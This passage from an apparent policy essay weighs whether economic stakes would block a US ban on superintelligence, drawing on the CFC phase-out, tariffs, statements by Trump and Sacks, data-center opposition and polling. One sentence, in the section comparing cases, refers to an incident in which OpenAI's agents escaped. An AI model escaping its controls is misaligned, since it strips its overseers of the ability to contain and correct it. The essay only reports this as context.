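The last row covers more than the chemicals and the chips. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) cites an industry estimate that American businesses used CFCs to produce $28 billion worth of goods and services a year. The AI figure is Furman's estimate of spending on data centers and their equipment. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first measures output and the second measures investment, much of it imported. They still suggest that the CFC ban affected a larger part of the economy than sales of the chemicals imply.

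Nvidia's shareholders would have far more reason to fight a ban than DuPont's did. The difference in what they could lose is larger than the difference in sales, because CFCs were a commodity with thin margins, while Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit.

### Which conditions a ban would meet

| Case | Size | Was the danger visible? | Compensation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
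| US tariffs | S&P 500 down 12% in four trading days | No | None at first | Mostly suspended in a week, partly restored later |
| Pandemic closures | US output down 8% in a quarter | Yes | Much of lost income | Governments kept them for weeks or months |
| Chinese property | Sector worth up to 29% of GDP | Mainly to officials | Little, and late | Partial retreat after two years |
| CFCs | Goods worth 0.6% of US GDP | Yes, after 1985 | Aid to poor countries | Completed ahead of schedule |

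In both cases where democratic governments kept to a costly policy, the public could see a danger, even though the damage was far away. California acted after COVID patients filled Italian hospitals, and the US Senate acted after a hole appeared in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The dangers of superintelligence are harder to picture. Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents have made them more concrete, but have not yet put large numbers of people in hospital. A ban proposed today would only weakly meet the condition that the public can see a danger, though one proposed after a serious AI accident might meet it fully.

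The US government could afford to compensate workers and suppliers. Stopping all data center spending would directly cost about 0.6 percent of US GDP, or $200 billion, in the first year, which is less than a tenth of the cost of the 2020 relief law. Shareholders would be harder to compensate, because they would not recover quickly from a permanent ban as they did from the 2020 downturn.

CFC producers such as DuPont had substitutes to sell. AI laboratories could keep selling their existing models, but they have no substitute that would earn them more than superintelligence. The nearest equivalent to DuPont might be a hyperscaler that gained from a limit on new chips. Such a company could split the industry's opposition to a ban.

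International agreement also mattered for CFCs, because it protected companies from foreign competitors that kept selling the chemicals. Only a treaty that included China would offer American AI companies similar protection.

The cost of replacing CFCs was spread so thinly over millions of refrigerators and cars that few buyers had reason to object. A ban on superintelligence would cost a few very rich companies and their largest shareholders the most, and they could afford to fight it for years.

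These comparisons can't establish which condition matters most, because there are more conditions than cases and the conditions tend to occur together. The 2020 closures had both a visible danger and generous compensation, so nobody can tell whether voters would have accepted the closures with only one of the two.

Other cases would also give a different impression. Ten years after the Montreal Protocol, the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries from new limits, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein thinks the US treated the two protocols differently mainly because Americans expected Kyoto to cost them a lot and protect them little. The economists Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, replying to Sunstein, thought Americans might respond better to climate policy presented as insurance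 against catastrophe. The argument for banning superintelligence is similar, but the Senate has never approved a climate treaty with binding limits on those grounds.

The four cases leave out policies that governments never tried. If structural power works as Lindblom described, it mainly keeps costly proposals from reaching a vote, and those proposals rarely become case studies. Looking only at announced policies therefore makes governments seem more willing to accept economic losses than they are. None of the four cases combines a lasting loss for shareholders with a danger that voters in a democracy can't yet see. The tariffs, whose first version lasted a week, came closest.

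## How economic stakes have figured in AI policy and public opinion

American officials have openly used AI's economic weight as an argument against restricting it. The clearest examples come from David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026. Trump makes economic arguments mainly when he defends data centers. When asked to slow AI down, he usually answers that China would win. A treaty that included China could answer that objection, but it wouldn't protect the pensions and construction jobs that depend on AI spending.

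### Sacks and the warning of a recession

On November 24, 2025, David Sacks cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI-related investment accounted for nearly half of US economic growth in the first half of the year. Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) reports that he warned a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers took this as support for a bailout, weeks after OpenAI's finance chief had raised the idea of a federal backstop. Sacks replied the next day that he opposed bailouts and saw no need for one.

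Sacks's earlier remark about a reversal in AI investment didn't mention a ban, and investment could also reverse because investors lost confidence. By May 2026, after leaving his post as AI adviser, he was more direct. He wrote that AI might be unpopular in polls but economic growth was popular, and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). This is nearly the whole argument that AI is too big to ban.

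His evidence was that AI had made up 75 percent of economic growth in the first quarter. Bove gets a similar share by adding up information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, which contributed 1.52 of the 2 percentage points of growth. That sum includes research unrelated to AI and does not subtract imports. Federal Reserve economists put AI's share of the same quarter's growth at roughly a third.

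Even if the 75 percent figure were right, Sacks's conclusion wouldn't follow. The economy would still grow at 0.5 percent without three-quarters of its 2 percent growth. It would shrink only if AI spending fell outright or if frightened investors and lenders also pulled back elsewhere. His November warning was about such a fall, so it is much easier to defend than his May one.

Sacks has also used other arguments. At Davos in January 2026, he said that 1,200 state AI laws could make the United States "lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026). In September, as co-chairman of a White House advisory council, he told the heads of the AI laboratories that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to develop it (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If he thought that stopping AI progress would halt the economy, he had a good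 reason not to suggest this, although he may only have been calling their bluff.

### Trump on money and on China

Trump's economic case for data centers is mostly about how they benefit the communities that accept them. In an August 2026 interview, he said they could be "bigger than oil". According to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026), he wrote on August 31 that communities would refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and he warned against killing "the Golden Goose". He added that China could not be happier about the opposition to data centers.

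Two weeks later, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the American lead would threaten national security. In Superville and Tang's account, neither man mentioned growth or share prices.

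RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) describes six social media posts that Trump made on September 14, the day AI shares fell. In them, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, described AI and data centers as "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History," and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites, but Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

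Trump also asked why an industry's leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and said that only China was happy about what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Press accounts of the posts quote nothing about pensions, that day's market or the risk of a recession. The bankruptcy remark is the closest he came to warning about the cost of regulation, and it concerned the companies.

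Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thinks AI appeals to Trump for several reasons, including the race with China, the construction boom and the rising stock market. In Basu's view, Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and calls for safety as an attempt to take it from him. If so, evidence that a ban would cost only half a percent of GDP might do little to change his mind.

Trump's remarks before President Xi Jinping's visit suggest that China is not his only concern. On September 24 he said he expected no agreement on AI guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). If he objected to limits only because China might get ahead, a joint limit should have interested him. He may have doubted that China would comply with one, or he may have wanted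 the AI boom to continue whatever China did.

In early November Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). By November 19 he was telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" or anything that would stifle "SI" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Trump uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, so he was opposing far more than a ban on superintelligence.

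News reports differ on one word of that speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, also gives "robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives "globalist regulation". The second wording would leave room for strict American rules, but a treaty like MIRI's would be unacceptable under either.

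Trump's statements therefore only partly support Senator Sanders's view that Trump is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". Trump has economic reasons for wanting data centers, but he justifies his refusal to slow AI development mostly by pointing to China. That may not be his real reason, since competition with China is probably easier to defend in public than share prices.

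Congress's motives are even harder to identify. Lawmakers have repeatedly failed to pass even narrow rules for AI, which could reflect a fear of economic damage. But AI companies are also spending millions of dollars on congressional races, according to ABC News. That spending could explain the inaction even if AI companies had no structural power, meaning influence that comes from the economy's dependence on their investment.

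People who want AI to slow down tend to acknowledge a cost without estimating it. Sam Altman wrote in September that pacing would be "well worth this cost", and ControlAI's leaders concede that a ban would mean giving up economic advantages. Neither the sponsors nor the opponents of the superintelligence bills appear to have published an estimate of what the bills would cost. A member of Congress weighing the economic objection would have few sources to consult except forecasts of an ordinary market slump.

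### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The Trump administration opposes robust regulation, but it has already taken AI models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, treats these steps as licensing in practice, although Trump's June executive order on AI had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

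Trump seems proud of the episode. In his September 14 posts, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

The order had little visible effect on the markets. Anthropic was still private in June, so it had no publicly traded shares. Stock markets fell sharply worldwide around June 23, but Fortune attributed the fall to changed expectations about the Federal Reserve.

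Anthropic's accounts suggest that the damage was small. All 19 days of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when the company's revenue rose about 144 percent from the previous quarter and it made an operating profit, according to Fortune's report on Anthropic's November securities filing. The growth rates in that report imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If Anthropic had earned nothing for 19 days, it would have lost $2.4 billion, about 0.3 percent of what the industry spends on data centers and their equipment in a year. The actual loss must have been smaller, because Anthropic could keep selling its older models.

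The order is good evidence that the US government can and will stop a leading company from selling its best product. It also shows that officials can act without waiting for Congress. But the order did not cause the kind of loss that a ban would. Customers could use an older Claude model or switch to a competitor for three weeks, and no hyperscaler had a reason to cancel a data center. Investors could reasonably expect the models to return. Under a ban, investors would have to write off the more capable models they had been counting on for later years.

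The government has also been willing to give up some sales to hold back China. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced American chips at data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard reports that the rule, which could cost American chipmakers some orders, is meant to keep Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. Trump's opposition to regulation evidently has exceptions, but we can't infer from them how he would treat a rule that slowed the United States as well.

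### Refusing data centers

Towns and states have turned down far larger sums than Anthropic could have lost in June. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. Most of these projects were only delayed, so developers may still have built many of them.

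Since then the opposition has reached states that usually welcome business. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new data center projects in summer 2026 to make sure they complied with the rules. Trump called the pause a mistake because other communities wanted the money. In August, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned AI companies that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat because of the backlash, ABC News reported.

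Supporters of data centers respond with job forecasts. In a study that Bove cites, the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, predicted that about 2,800 data centers would create nearly 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones. The temporary jobs would equal more than half of all US construction workers, so that figure presumably includes jobs in other industries or adds up many years of work. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 319,000 extra construction jobs is a better guide to the present. Brookings researchers found that the local benefits of a typical large data center decline substantially once construction ends.

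People who live near data centers pay some of the costs. Vice President JD Vance guessed that 99 percent of the backlash had come from places where data centers raised utility bills. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of Americans worried that AI would make their electricity more expensive. In a Pew Research Center survey, more Americans thought data centers hurt than helped the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'*).

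A moratorium on data centers is politically easier than a ban on superintelligence. A homeowner who objects to a data center wants to avoid a higher bill next year, and the only investment lost is in a building that doesn't exist yet. The homeowner's retirement account is unaffected because the company can build somewhere else. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center complex worth about $3.6 billion, and the developer continued to pursue the project outside the city limits. A superintelligence ban backed by an international treaty is meant to prevent companies from relocating in this way.

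The moratoria count against one part of the too-big-to-ban argument. Voters don't automatically accept that a large investment is good for them, and politicians in both parties have noticed. But Vance's proposal that data centers supply their own electricity might satisfy many of the same voters, which would mean they were objecting to their electricity bills rather than to superintelligence.

### What pollsters have asked

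Surveys on slowing or prohibiting advanced AI usually find large majorities in favor, but their questions rarely mention what doing so would cost. Three of the better-known surveys show the range of questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned the third.

| Survey | US adults | Question | Result | Cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | Whether to pause some kinds of AI development for six months | 69% in favor | None |
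| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed | Slower AI development |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable | None |

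YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of profound risks to society, and gave them no reason to oppose one. The research group Rethink Priorities worded its question differently in a poll later that month and found only 51 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed. Wording alone can therefore move support by almost 20 percentage points, even when the questions don't mention money.

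The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent also combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once scientists had shown it to be safe. The second group might prefer a pause to a ban with no end date. The two policies could look the same in practice for decades, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company's shareholders.

Gallup's question is the most useful of the three for judging the economic argument, because respondents have to choose. But many Americans would gladly accept slower AI development, and some would see it as a benefit. The question doesn't mention a recession, a higher unemployment rate or a smaller retirement account.

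There seem to be no polls that weigh a ban on superintelligence against losses of that kind. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the too-big-to-ban argument is about what voters would do once they felt the loss. Sacks could be right that growth is more popular than AI is unpopular, but these surveys would not show it.

Climate polling suggests how much support for a ban might fall if people expected it to cost them money. In November 2018, the University of Chicago's energy institute and the AP-NORC polling center asked Americans whether they would support a monthly fee on their electricity bill to combat climate change. Fifty-seven percent supported a $1 fee, but only 23 percent supported a $40 fee. The comparison is imperfect because everyone pays an electricity bill, whereas almost half of families have no retirement account that could lose value, so their support for a ban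 might fall less.

A better survey would divide people at random into two groups. It could ask the first group whether they support a ban, and ask the second the same question but with economic losses attached, such as a 10% fall in retirement accounts and a half-percentage-point rise in unemployment. The difference in support between the groups would measure how much those losses matter to people. It would still understate the political danger, because people are calmer when reading about a recession in a survey than when living through one.

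### Fear of losing jobs

Many voters also have an economic reason to support a ban, since they expect AI to take jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults a year earlier found that 64 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5 percent expected more.

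Both questions concern jobs nationwide, which tend to matter more to American voters than their own finances do. Superville and Tang report that former President Barack Obama has advised Democrats to campaign on the subject and explain where AI might displace workers and how the party would respond.

The boom has done little to reassure people about work. The US economy added only 156,000 jobs in 2025 and would have lost jobs without health care, according to Bove. When the government reported 3.4 percent growth just before the November 2026 midterm elections, Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, called it a powerful bragging point for Trump and noted that it might be at odds with Americans' frustration over the cost of living. If growth doesn't bring jobs or cheaper groceries, it may win a government fewer votes than Sacks assumes, and a government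 that gives it up may also lose fewer.

Owners and workers have conflicting interests in future AI as well as in the current labor market. Part of what investors hope to earn from very advanced AI is money that companies now pay in wages. A customer service worker who owns no shares could lose a job if those hopes come true and would lose little directly if they collapsed, so the high value of AI shares is a reason for that worker to worry. A retired person with an index fund has savings to lose if the hopes collapse, and no job to protect.

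Voters worried about jobs could ask for retraining, higher taxes on AI companies or stronger unemployment benefits instead of a ban, and politicians could offer all of these without frightening investors as much. A ban would also leave existing models legal, so it might come too late to save the job of a customer service worker who voted for it.

The jobs a ban saved would be as hard to see as the disaster it prevented. If the ban set off a recession, unemployment would rise among people who had supported it to protect their jobs. The ban's sponsors would have a stronger case if AI had caused large and obvious layoffs before the vote, because voters could then compare those layoffs with the jobs lost in a recession.
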